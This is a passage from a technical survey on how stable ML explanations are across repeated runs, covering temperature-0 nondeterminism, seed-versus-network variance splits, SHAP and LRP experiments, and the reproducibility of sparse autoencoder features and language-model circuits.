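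To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent a large language model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model ran at "temperature 0", a setting at which it always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, so in theory every answer should have been the same. It gave 80 different answers, the most common one 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. The first 102 words or fragments were the same in every answer. At the next one, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The model then continued the two groups of answers from different text.

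All 1,000 answers were identical when the software added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

For a classifier, the consequences are usually milder, because a small change in a score rarely changes the class. They could be serious when a language model writes the explanation, as one did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because one early difference in wording could lead the model to a different rule, even at temperature 0. A simple precaution when explaining a classifier is to label the query sample once and save the labels, so that every later extraction uses the same ones.

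### Why a deterministic procedure can still be unstable

Once an analyst has controlled all these sources, the procedure repeats exactly. A fixed seed only repeats one draw from the range of possible results, so exact repetition does not show that the explanation is stable. In the unstabilised extractions from the breast-tissue forest, the most common structure appeared in only 11 of 100 runs. Fixing the seed would have made all 100 runs return the same structure, but about nine in ten other seeds, or more, would still have returned a different one.

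A fixed seed also makes it easy to select a convenient result. Suppose a tree that never mentions a sensitive feature appears in 2% of extractions. Someone who tries 100 seeds has an 87% chance of finding such a tree, and can then publish it with its seed. Anyone who checks the work will reproduce the tree exactly. A related problem is sharing a seed between runs that are supposed to be independent, which inflated the apparent agreement in one comparison of features from language models.

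Replacing random choices with fixed rules does not solve the problem either. Trees A and B tie at the root, so a program that always prefers the first column returns tree A every time, but it returns tree B if x₂ is moved to the first column. The order of the questions then depends on the column order, not on the network. The scikit-learn developers considered a change that would always select the same feature in a tie.

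Saving the query sample has a similar limit when splits are nearly tied. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.52, the worse root scores better on about 19% of samples of 1,000 inputs. An analyst who draws one sample, saves it and uses a fixed rule for ties has a deterministic procedure, but about one in five such analysts would get the worse root on every run.

Repeatability also does not imply that the surrogate is good. Greedy learners cannot guarantee the best overall tree, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide warns, so a deterministic one can return the same inferior tree on every run.

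A repeatable surrogate can even be nearly as uninformative as the constant output in Turney's example. One of Eshbaugh's networks learned x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4 with an R² of 0.98. (R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a constant equal to the average.) The function has the same value at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is practically flat. Refitting the linear surrogate would give the same line, but its fidelity, measured as R², was −0.01.

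An overall fidelity score exposes a failure as complete as this one but can miss a partial failure. Eshbaugh also fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicted California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in that range but only 0.29 among the lowest 10% of incomes. Even if the procedure returns the same formula every time, that formula describes the network much less well there.

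A procedure that uses random draws can also get high stability scores because its surrogate is inflexible. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested this with LIME on a neural network with four hidden layers. They repeated each explanation with new random variations of the input. They measured stability by the average cosine similarity between the resulting lists of feature weights, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions. The surrogates were a linear model, an ordinary tree, and a "neural decision tree", which replaces a tree's sharp splits with gradual ones and then tunes them with neural network training.

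| Dataset | Surrogate | Stability | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Linear model | 0.999 | 0.297 |
| California Housing | Ordinary tree | 0.999 | 0.890 |
| California Housing | Neural decision tree | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Digits | Linear model | 0.980 | 0.243 |
| Digits | Ordinary tree | 0.961 | 0.440 |
| Digits | Neural decision tree | 0.816 | 0.577 |

On both datasets, the linear model had the lowest fidelity and the highest or joint-highest stability. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos conclude that near-perfect stability in LIME variants often results from an inflexible surrogate. A linear model has few ways to fit a new sample, so refitting it gives nearly the same weights even when they describe the network badly.

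The trade-off does not always hold. On the California data, the ordinary tree was as stable as the linear model and had three times its fidelity. On a third dataset, Ames Housing, the linear model was both more stable and more faithful than the neural decision tree. High stability therefore does not indicate whether a surrogate is good or poor.

Cosine similarity also makes the scores look more reassuring than they are, because it can be 0.97 or even 0.99 when two runs differ in ways a reader would notice. For example, if one run gives three features the weights 1, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0 and 0.1, the runs rank different features second, yet their similarity is 0.99.

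Bouyahia and Kalogeratos defend the lower stability of their method by arguing that some variation increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. Johansson and colleagues make a similar argument about rule sets. Both arguments hold only if the user compares several runs.

### Why determinism is still worth having

Determinism still helps to establish why two explanations differ. Suppose a hospital retrains a network and extracts a new tree that differs from the old one. If the procedure varies as much as the unstabilised extraction from the breast-tissue forest did, two runs on the *same* model have at least a 96% chance of giving different structures. The difference would then be almost no evidence that the network had changed.

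If the procedure is deterministic and the saved query sample and software are unchanged, only the network's labels can differ between the two extractions. A different tree therefore proves that the old and new networks disagree on at least one of the saved inputs. The disagreement may be small, since a single changed label can reverse a near-tie between candidate splits. The analyst can measure it by counting the labels that changed.

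A saved query sample is more useful than a fixed seed for comparing trees extracted before and after a network is retrained. If retraining changes one split near the top of a TREPAN tree, the same random sequence produces different inputs for the nodes below it. Some of the differences lower in the trees may then come from the new inputs rather than from the network.

A comparison by Monke and colleagues shows that differences are hard to interpret when the procedure's own variation is unknown. They applied several feature-importance methods to neural networks and to the equivalent trees from RENTT. For one method, BreakDown, the two sets of scores on a flower-classification task typically differed by more than twice the average size of the scores. Monke and colleagues interpret such differences as a failure of implementation invariance.

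That interpretation is doubtful, because the methods work from a model's outputs and do not examine how it computes them. If the network and the tree gave the same outputs for every input a method tried, only random sampling or rounding could make the scores differ. The outputs may also have differed on some inputs, because these methods create artificial inputs, some of which could reach branches that RENTT had left out of the tree. Running each method with the same random draws on both models would rule out sampling as the cause. Where that is impossible, one can run the method repeatedly on the network alone and attribute a difference to the model only if it exceeds the differences between those runs.

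## Experiments that separate variation in the method from variation in the network

To judge whether a difference between two explanations probably reflects the networks, researchers can compare how much explanations vary between networks with how much they vary when the method is repeated on one network. They have done this mainly for explanations of single predictions. The three main experiments in this section all concern such explanations, so they are relevant here for their design and not as evidence about global surrogates.

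### The two-seed design

Some earlier work varied only the training seed. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten seeds each and compared how the networks weighted the words of the same text. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds. One of their three explanation methods was LIME, whose random sampling may also have caused some of the differences between its explanations.

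The two-seed design separates variation in the method from variation in the network. The experimenter first runs the method with several seeds on one fixed network, then runs it with one fixed seed on several networks trained with different seeds. If a global surrogate method generates its own query inputs, changing its seed would also change those inputs.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the exact relation between the two kinds of variation. Let R be a number taken from the explanation, such as the importance of income. If the network and the method's seed vary independently, then

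variance of R = variance of the network averages + average variance within a network

A network's average is the mean of R over all the method's seeds. The first term on the right is the between-network part and the second is the within-network part.

The following invented scores give the importance of income, in percent, for two networks and two method seeds. We assume that these are the only possibilities and that they are equally likely.

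| | Method seed 1 | Method seed 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 54 | 66 | 60 | 36 |

The averages, 40 and 60, are each 10 away from the overall mean of 50, so the between-network variance is 100. The within-network variance is the average of 4 and 36, which is 20. The total variance is 120, and five sixths of it comes from differences between the networks.

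The same table shows that fixing the method at a single seed can misstate the variance between networks. With seed 1, the networks score 38 and 54, a variance of 64. With seed 2, they score 42 and 66, a variance of 144. Neither equals the between-network variance of 100, because changing the seed moves network 2's score more than network 1's. Running several seeds on every network avoids this problem. In a real experiment with k independent runs per network, the network averages still contain some of the method's noise. Their variance overstates the between-network variance by about the within-network variance divided by k, so the analyst should subtract that amount.

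A design that needs less computation draws one new method seed for each network. Chen and colleagues used this design with LIME and point out that it estimates the total variance, but not how much comes from the method and how much from the network.

The shares of variance also depend on which number the analyst calculates from the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) splits the variance of scores that rate automatic descriptions of a language model's features. For Apertus-8B, differences in paraphrase accounted for 57% of the variance in one score but 5% in two others.

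### SHAP on small and large datasets

SHAP is a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features, giving each a score. It estimates how the model's output changes when a feature is added to various combinations of the others. The model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP fills in the absent ones from a set of real cases, called the background sample. Changing the background sample can change the scores even when the model and the case being explained stay the same.

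Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, applied the two-seed design to neural networks and tree-based models on four datasets. To measure the method's own variation, they froze a model and explained the same cases with five background samples of 100 rows each. To measure the effect of training, they kept the explainer's setting fixed and changed the model's seed. They then compared pairs of runs, for instance by checking whether the three most important features were the same.

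On the two small datasets (392 women assessed for diabetes and 988 loan applicants), a new model generally caused more disagreement than a new background sample. On the two large datasets, with about 45,000 cases each, a new background sample caused more. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models vary more when training data are limited. The background sample, by contrast, had 100 rows for every dataset.

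The balance between the two sources of variation therefore depends on how much computation the analyst uses. For one type of neural network on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs on the same network. With 1,600 background rows, this fell to 19%. For surrogates, a larger query sample should similarly reduce the variation within networks but not the variation between them. A variance split for a surrogate method would thus be hard to interpret without the number of queries.

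Hwang and colleagues did not run every method seed on every model, so the experiment compares the two spreads but does not fully split the variance. On the small credit dataset, the seed did not control which feature combinations SHAP sampled, so the runs intended to vary only the model may include some of the method's variation. The experiment also covers only four datasets, which differ in more than size, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

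### Five networks and five explainer seeds

In the doctoral thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) found a clearer difference between the two sources of variation. The networks used weekly records of students' clicks to predict whether they would pass an online course. The main explanation method was a counterfactual one, which searches for a small change in a student's behaviour that would reverse the prediction and converts that change into importance scores.

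For each of four courses, Swamy trained five networks with different seeds and explained each network's predictions for the same 100 students. Swamy then explained the most accurate network's predictions five times per student, each time with a different explainer seed. The importance scores varied much more between networks than between explainer seeds, and in two courses the explainer seed made almost no difference.

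The five networks for each course had similar accuracy. In one course on digital signal processing, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for passing and failing students) was about 98%. Yet the time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one network and zero in another. The share of each video that students replayed mattered in only two of the five networks.

The experiment used several explainer seeds on only one network per course, so its estimate of the variation within a network could be unrepresentative. In the invented table, an experimenter who happened to choose network 1 would estimate this variation as 4 instead of 20. In the actual experiment, the same pattern appeared in all four courses, so it is less likely to be an accident.

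The explainer seed contributed little variation with this counterfactual method, but that result does not extend to every explanation method. When Swamy added two smaller courses and repeated the comparison with LIME and SHAP, both the training seed and the explainer seed caused a lot of variation.

Swamy also tried to make the networks more alike by training them on additional inputs altered to mislead them. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the counterfactual explanations varied less between networks in some courses. The LIME and SHAP explanations showed no consistent improvement, and in one small course they varied more.

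### Two hundred language models and a deterministic method

An experiment can also remove within-network variation by using a method with no random step. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers and gives each word a relevance score. In each setting, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model to classify texts, using a different seed for each copy. They kept a subset of models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and explained only texts to which all of these models gave the same label.

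Any difference between the explanations of the same text must then come from training. Loncour and colleagues measured stability by correlating each model's relevance scores with the average scores of the other models. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores always followed the same pattern, and random scores would give about 0.

Their simplest task used ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". The 100 models they kept were all perfectly accurate, and stability was close to 1, with nearly all the relevance on the name. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so the class depended only on whether the sentence contained "John". The models could still learn the task perfectly, but stability for sentences without "John" fell to about 0.7.

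Comparing explanations with an average also makes agreement look higher than comparing two models' explanations directly. If all pairs of models were equally correlated, a stability of 0.7 would correspond to a pairwise correlation of only about 0.5.

The drop to 0.7 does not prove that the models relied on different evidence. The correct evidence for the second class is the absence of "John", but LRP can assign relevance only to words that are present. It therefore spreads the relevance over words that do not matter, and small differences between models can then change the pattern. A tree surrogate could have the same problem with a diagonal boundary, because even a deterministic procedure might extract noticeably different trees from two networks with almost the same boundary.

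Stability also differed significantly between two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts were easier to explain consistently because their vocabulary separates the classes more clearly. Networks trained from scratch may differ more from one another than these did, because all the models for a given task started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the data order, the units temporarily switched off in training and the starting weights of the final classification layers.

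### When different explanations are both correct

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured the Rashomon effect among equally accurate models, also called model multiplicity, by training pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. They used separate pools to vary the initial weights, the order of the data, the units switched off during training, or all three together.

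On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy and rarely differed from that by more than a percentage point. But at least two of them gave different labels for up to about half of the test images. This figure includes every image on which any two networks disagree, so it is much higher than the disagreement between a typical pair, which can be at most 28% if each network is wrong on 14% of images.

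Apicella and colleagues then looked only at inputs on which two networks agreed, and compared the most important features according to four methods, including LRP. The features often differed. On the three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap, while on images the source of randomness mattered less. They caution that different importance scores do not prove that the networks have different internal mechanisms.

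Model multiplicity means that a deterministic procedure can return different trees for two equally accurate networks, and both trees can be correct. If two features always coincide in the training data, one network may learn to use the first and another the second, with identical accuracy. A faithful surrogate should use the same feature as its network. High retraining stability is therefore not always desirable, because a procedure that returned the same tree for both networks would be wrong about at least one of them on inputs where the features differ.

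People who use explanations may not expect similar models to give different reasons for the same prediction. When Swamy asked 15 learning scientists to imagine two models with the same design and accuracy that agreed that a student was struggling but gave slightly different reasons, three could not. Participants trusted the models less as the models' reasons diverged further, but their trust in two human teaching assistants who disagreed in the same way did not fall.

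Whether variation between networks matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A bank that has to account for one deployed network needs an explanation of that network, regardless of what other networks might have learned, but a biologist who wants to know which genes are linked to a disease needs more than one model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier work that treats a feature's importance as a range over all well-performing models rather than a single value from one model.

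### What is missing for global surrogates

The design and the variance split apply directly to numbers taken from a global surrogate, such as a feature's importance or whether the tree splits on income first (scored as 1 or 0). For whole trees, an analyst can compare the average distance between trees from the same network with the average distance between trees from different networks. This is the natural analogue because a variance equals half the average squared difference between two independent results.

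*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) makes a similar distinction for other global explanations, namely average feature effects and overall importance scores. It separates the sampling error for one fixed model from the larger uncertainty that includes refitting the model.

The measured sizes of the variation from the method and the variation from the network do not apply to global surrogates. A global surrogate summarises many predictions, so differences between networks on individual inputs may partly cancel out, which would make surrogates more stable than local explanations. But a small difference between networks can also reverse a near-tie between candidate splits in a surrogate tree and change all the splits below it. The three experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

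Studies of extracted trees have used parts of this design. Bastani and colleagues compared ten trees extracted from one forest, which measures how much the trees vary when the explained model is fixed. They also report median fidelity over 20 random divisions of the data, but this does not show whether the trees from different divisions agree. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) extracted trees from image classifiers trained with three seeds and averaged the trees' accuracy and number of splits over the seeds. Those averages could be the same even if the trees had no splits in common.

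*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) separates the two sources of variation for a practical reason. The method trains networks that small trees can imitate, and it uses an auxiliary model to predict a tree's average decision path length from the network's weights. Random choices in tree fitting could give different lengths for the same network, which made this prediction harder, so the researchers fixed the tree learner's seed. The length then depended only on the network, but another seed could give a different spread between networks, as in the invented table.

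None of these experiments measures structural agreement both among surrogates of the same neural network and between surrogates of different networks. A direct test would train a set of equally accurate networks on the same data, extract several surrogates from each with new query samples, and compare all the surrogates with the same structural measure. It would also report how often the networks themselves disagree, because without that figure, a large difference between their surrogates could either correctly describe a difference between the networks or result from near-ties.

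## Repeated extraction of features and circuits from language models

Most experiments that repeatedly extract trees or rules have used random forests. The largest repeated experiments on neural networks have studied sparse autoencoders and circuits, two other kinds of explanation, which describe the inside of a language model. In one, researchers trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model.

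### Surrogates for a layer and for a task

A language model divides text into tokens (words or word fragments) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. In GPT-2, a small model that many of these experiments use, the list has 768 numbers. Few of these numbers have a clear meaning on their own, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

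A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from such patterns, called features. Given the activations h of one token, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W_enc and W_dec and the biases b_enc and b_dec so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, so only a few features contribute to the reconstruction for each token. In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest entries. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature and describe the feature in words, such as "reflexive pronouns".

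An autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer's activations. Its usual measure of fidelity is explained variance, the equivalent of R² for vectors. Training an autoencoder on a frozen model counts as one extraction, so training another on the same model with a new seed tests extraction stability.

A circuit is a part of the network that supposedly produces one behaviour, such as choosing a singular verb after "The book on the table". The network's components are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. A circuit is usually a set of edges, which are connections between these components. To test a circuit, researchers let its edges respond to the prompt and hold every other edge at the value it takes for a contrasting prompt, such as "The books on the table". If the output hardly changes, the circuit is a faithful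 surrogate for the model on that task.

An autoencoder imitates a single layer of a network and a circuit imitates its behavior on a single task, so neither is a global surrogate. But the same question applies to both, whether repeated extraction gives the same result, and these experiments are large enough to show patterns that the smaller ones with trees and rules cannot.

### Matching features before comparing them

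The features of an autoencoder, like the units in a hidden layer, have no fixed order, so feature 1 in one run need not correspond to feature 1 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair up the features first. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose one run finds features A1 and A2, another finds B1 and B2, and the similarities are:

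| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. Pairing the most similar features first matches A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching efficiently, even for thousands of features.

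One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, however poor the match, so researchers also set a minimum cosine similarity, usually 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine below 0.2.

However, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity in direction and similarity in activation are independent. Two features can have identical directions but never be active on the same token, or always be active together but have directions at right angles. One-to-one matching also fails when a single feature in one run is split into two in another, because one of the halves is left without its true partner. Their alternative, optimal transport, can match one feature to several. If the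 two new features carry 75% and 25% of the original's squared activation, the original is matched to them in those proportions.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether features matched across seeds have the same effect. Li used two vision encoders, networks that turn images into activations, and trained five autoencoders in each of three settings. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match in an autoencoder trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

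Many of the failures were poor matches. A rule that required a cosine of at least 0.96 between the features' output directions, and at least 0.71 between the weights that detect them, correctly predicted the result for more than 96% of pairs. The usual threshold of 0.7 is much looser than 0.96, so it may count features as the same when removing them has different effects. Language models could differ from vision encoders in this respect.

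### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the seed for their starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the other autoencoder when matched by encoder weights and when matched by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger.

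Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to the training search. The training loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), and the starting weights affect which one a run reaches. Sampling error cannot explain the differences, because the two runs used identical data. The variation is thus more like that from G-REX's random search than that from TREPAN's random inputs.

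The unshared features were often interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight runs. A list of features from one run therefore omits many that appear in other runs.

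Some earlier comparisons had found better agreement. Balagansky and colleagues had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models using Gemma Scope, a published collection of autoencoders. Gemma Scope's developers then told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed. The autoencoders therefore shared starting weights, and corresponding features began in the same direction, which probably made the matches look better than they would have with independent runs. Other researchers had found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds in GPT-2, but their autoencoders had fewer features and used a different function σ.

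A comparison of two runs cannot show whether a missing feature is usually missing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one run, they calculated

reappearance = (number of other runs with a feature at cosine 0.7 or more) ÷ 95

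The mean was about 0.75, but few features were near it. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable.

The 75% and 42% figures are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models, parts of the network and matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues required only one similar direction, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested Pythia 160M with 32,768 features, more than half of the features in each of three layers were stable. A percentage of shared features, like a Dice score for rules, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

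Larger autoencoders may find at least as many reproducible features as smaller ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with those most common in the data. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had 131,000 features. This fits the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that stable features are active more often than unstable ones. It is also compatible with the falling percentages of Paulo and Belrose, which correspond to about 14,000 features (42% of 32,768) and about 39,000 features (30% of 131,000), though the two percentages come from different models.

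To check that the agreement reflected what GPT-2 had learned, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable across seeds, but many scored highly on an automatic test of how accurately a written description predicts when a feature is active. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and reappearance across seeds is a useful additional check.

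### Unstable features and recurring subspaces

Unstable features contribute less to the autoencoder's reconstruction than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features of each kind from the reconstruction, with four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely lowered the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. They found the same pattern when they fed the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

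According to their descriptions, unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as words that start with "wr", while stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose.

This is reassuring for someone who wants an overall account of a layer, but less so for someone searching for a rare behaviour, because a feature active on few tokens has little effect on an average, however much it matters on those tokens.

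One explanation for the instability is that different runs describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. For example, suppose one run finds the three features

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another finds

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The highest cosine between any feature in the first set and any in the second is 2/3, so no feature counts as reappearing at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and each can be rotated into the other. If the activations have no preferred direction in that space, the two sets reconstruct them equally well, just as two different splits at the root of a decision tree can be equally good.

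Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features captured almost as much of the variation among another run's unstable features as the other run's own main directions did. However, the shared region is large. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. We learn much less about the model from knowing that a feature lies somewhere in a region of that size than we would from a readable feature.

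Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Ambiguity within a shared subspace is therefore enough to produce the pattern seen in GPT-2. They acknowledge that this ambiguity may not cause every unstable feature in a real model.

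More training does not eliminate unstable features. As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Theory predicts such a floor when several solutions are equally good.

### Pooling features across runs

Changing the type of autoencoder can make features more stable, often at a cost in fidelity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

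| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU version has almost no unstable features but reconstructs the activations less accurately than the TopK version with a similar number of active features. The surrogates in LIME showed the same trade-off between stability and accuracy. However, JumpReLU matches the explained variance of the second TopK version with about a third as many unstable features, so greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction.

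Pooling features across runs avoids the trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several autoencoders, dropped any feature whose cosine similarity to one already in the pool was 0.7 or more, and calculated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They then initialized a new autoencoder with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

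The new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its average score for predicting when features are active from their written descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests of how precisely the features isolate a concept fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. An autoencoder built from the features that reappeared *least* often did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

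Pooling improved stability without a noticeable loss of fidelity. It needs several complete training runs, though a modest number was enough in this experiment. Selecting features because they recur guarantees some stability across the runs in the pool. A stronger test would therefore build two autoencoders from separate groups of seeds and compare them. The brief training made some features less likely to reappear, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

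### Why circuits vary

A circuit discovery method scores each edge by how much the output changes when the edge takes its value from a contrasting prompt. It averages the scores over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. These prompts are the query sample and the main source of variation between runs.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this variation through each step. When they first calculated exact scores for GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact scores need too much computation for most methods, which instead estimate them from gradients, a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An average over a limited set of prompts is therefore imprecise, and edges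 with scores near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit by chance, much as near-tied splits change places in a tree.

They then repeated the whole discovery process on new sets of prompts, using three language models and three simple tasks. The overlap in the table is the mean Jaccard score for the edges of two circuits. The circuit error, which equals one minus fidelity, is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's.

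| New set of prompts | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (drawn from the original prompts, with repeats) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The order of the rows is surprising, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The rows may therefore reflect differences in how the datasets were made. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one of the three tasks. The table shows that circuits vary, but it does not reliably rank the causes.

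The settings of the discovery method had an even larger effect. For one task, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 edges and another of 10 edges in the same model, using different ways of averaging the scores and replacing activations. As with trees, circuits with similar fidelity can differ in structure. These two had errors of 0.19 and 0.20 but shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

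Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 in at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also note that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally good, since small samples and approximate scores may cause some of it.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variation, which need different remedies. The first appears when circuit discovery is repeated with new prompts from the same distribution. A standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input in small steps from the contrasting prompt to the original one and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step.

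Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives the edge a score of 1 × 3 = 3. The new method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. This is close to the edge's actual effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar fidelity.

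Rephrasing causes the second kind of variation, and better scores do not remove it. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing whether GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits formed two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. The model appears to solve what people regard as one task in at least two ways. A circuit averaged over many templates can hide this, which may be why Méloux and colleagues found fairly high overlap after paraphrasing.

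A circuit that changes with the template can be correct each time, like a surrogate that changes after retraining, so this difference is not a fault in the discovery method. But calling either circuit "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" would be a mistake. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for such a task, because the possible templates are unlimited.

The third kind concerns a circuit's measured quality on individual prompts, and it is mostly harmless. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

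U = |1 − (effect in the circuit) ÷ (effect in the full model)|

where the effect is the change in output between the contrasting and original prompts. If the effect is 0.8 in the model and 0.6 in the circuit, U is 0.25. If it is 0.01 in the model and 0.21 in the circuit, U is 20, although the gap is 0.2 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually came from prompts on which the full model's own effect was close to zero.

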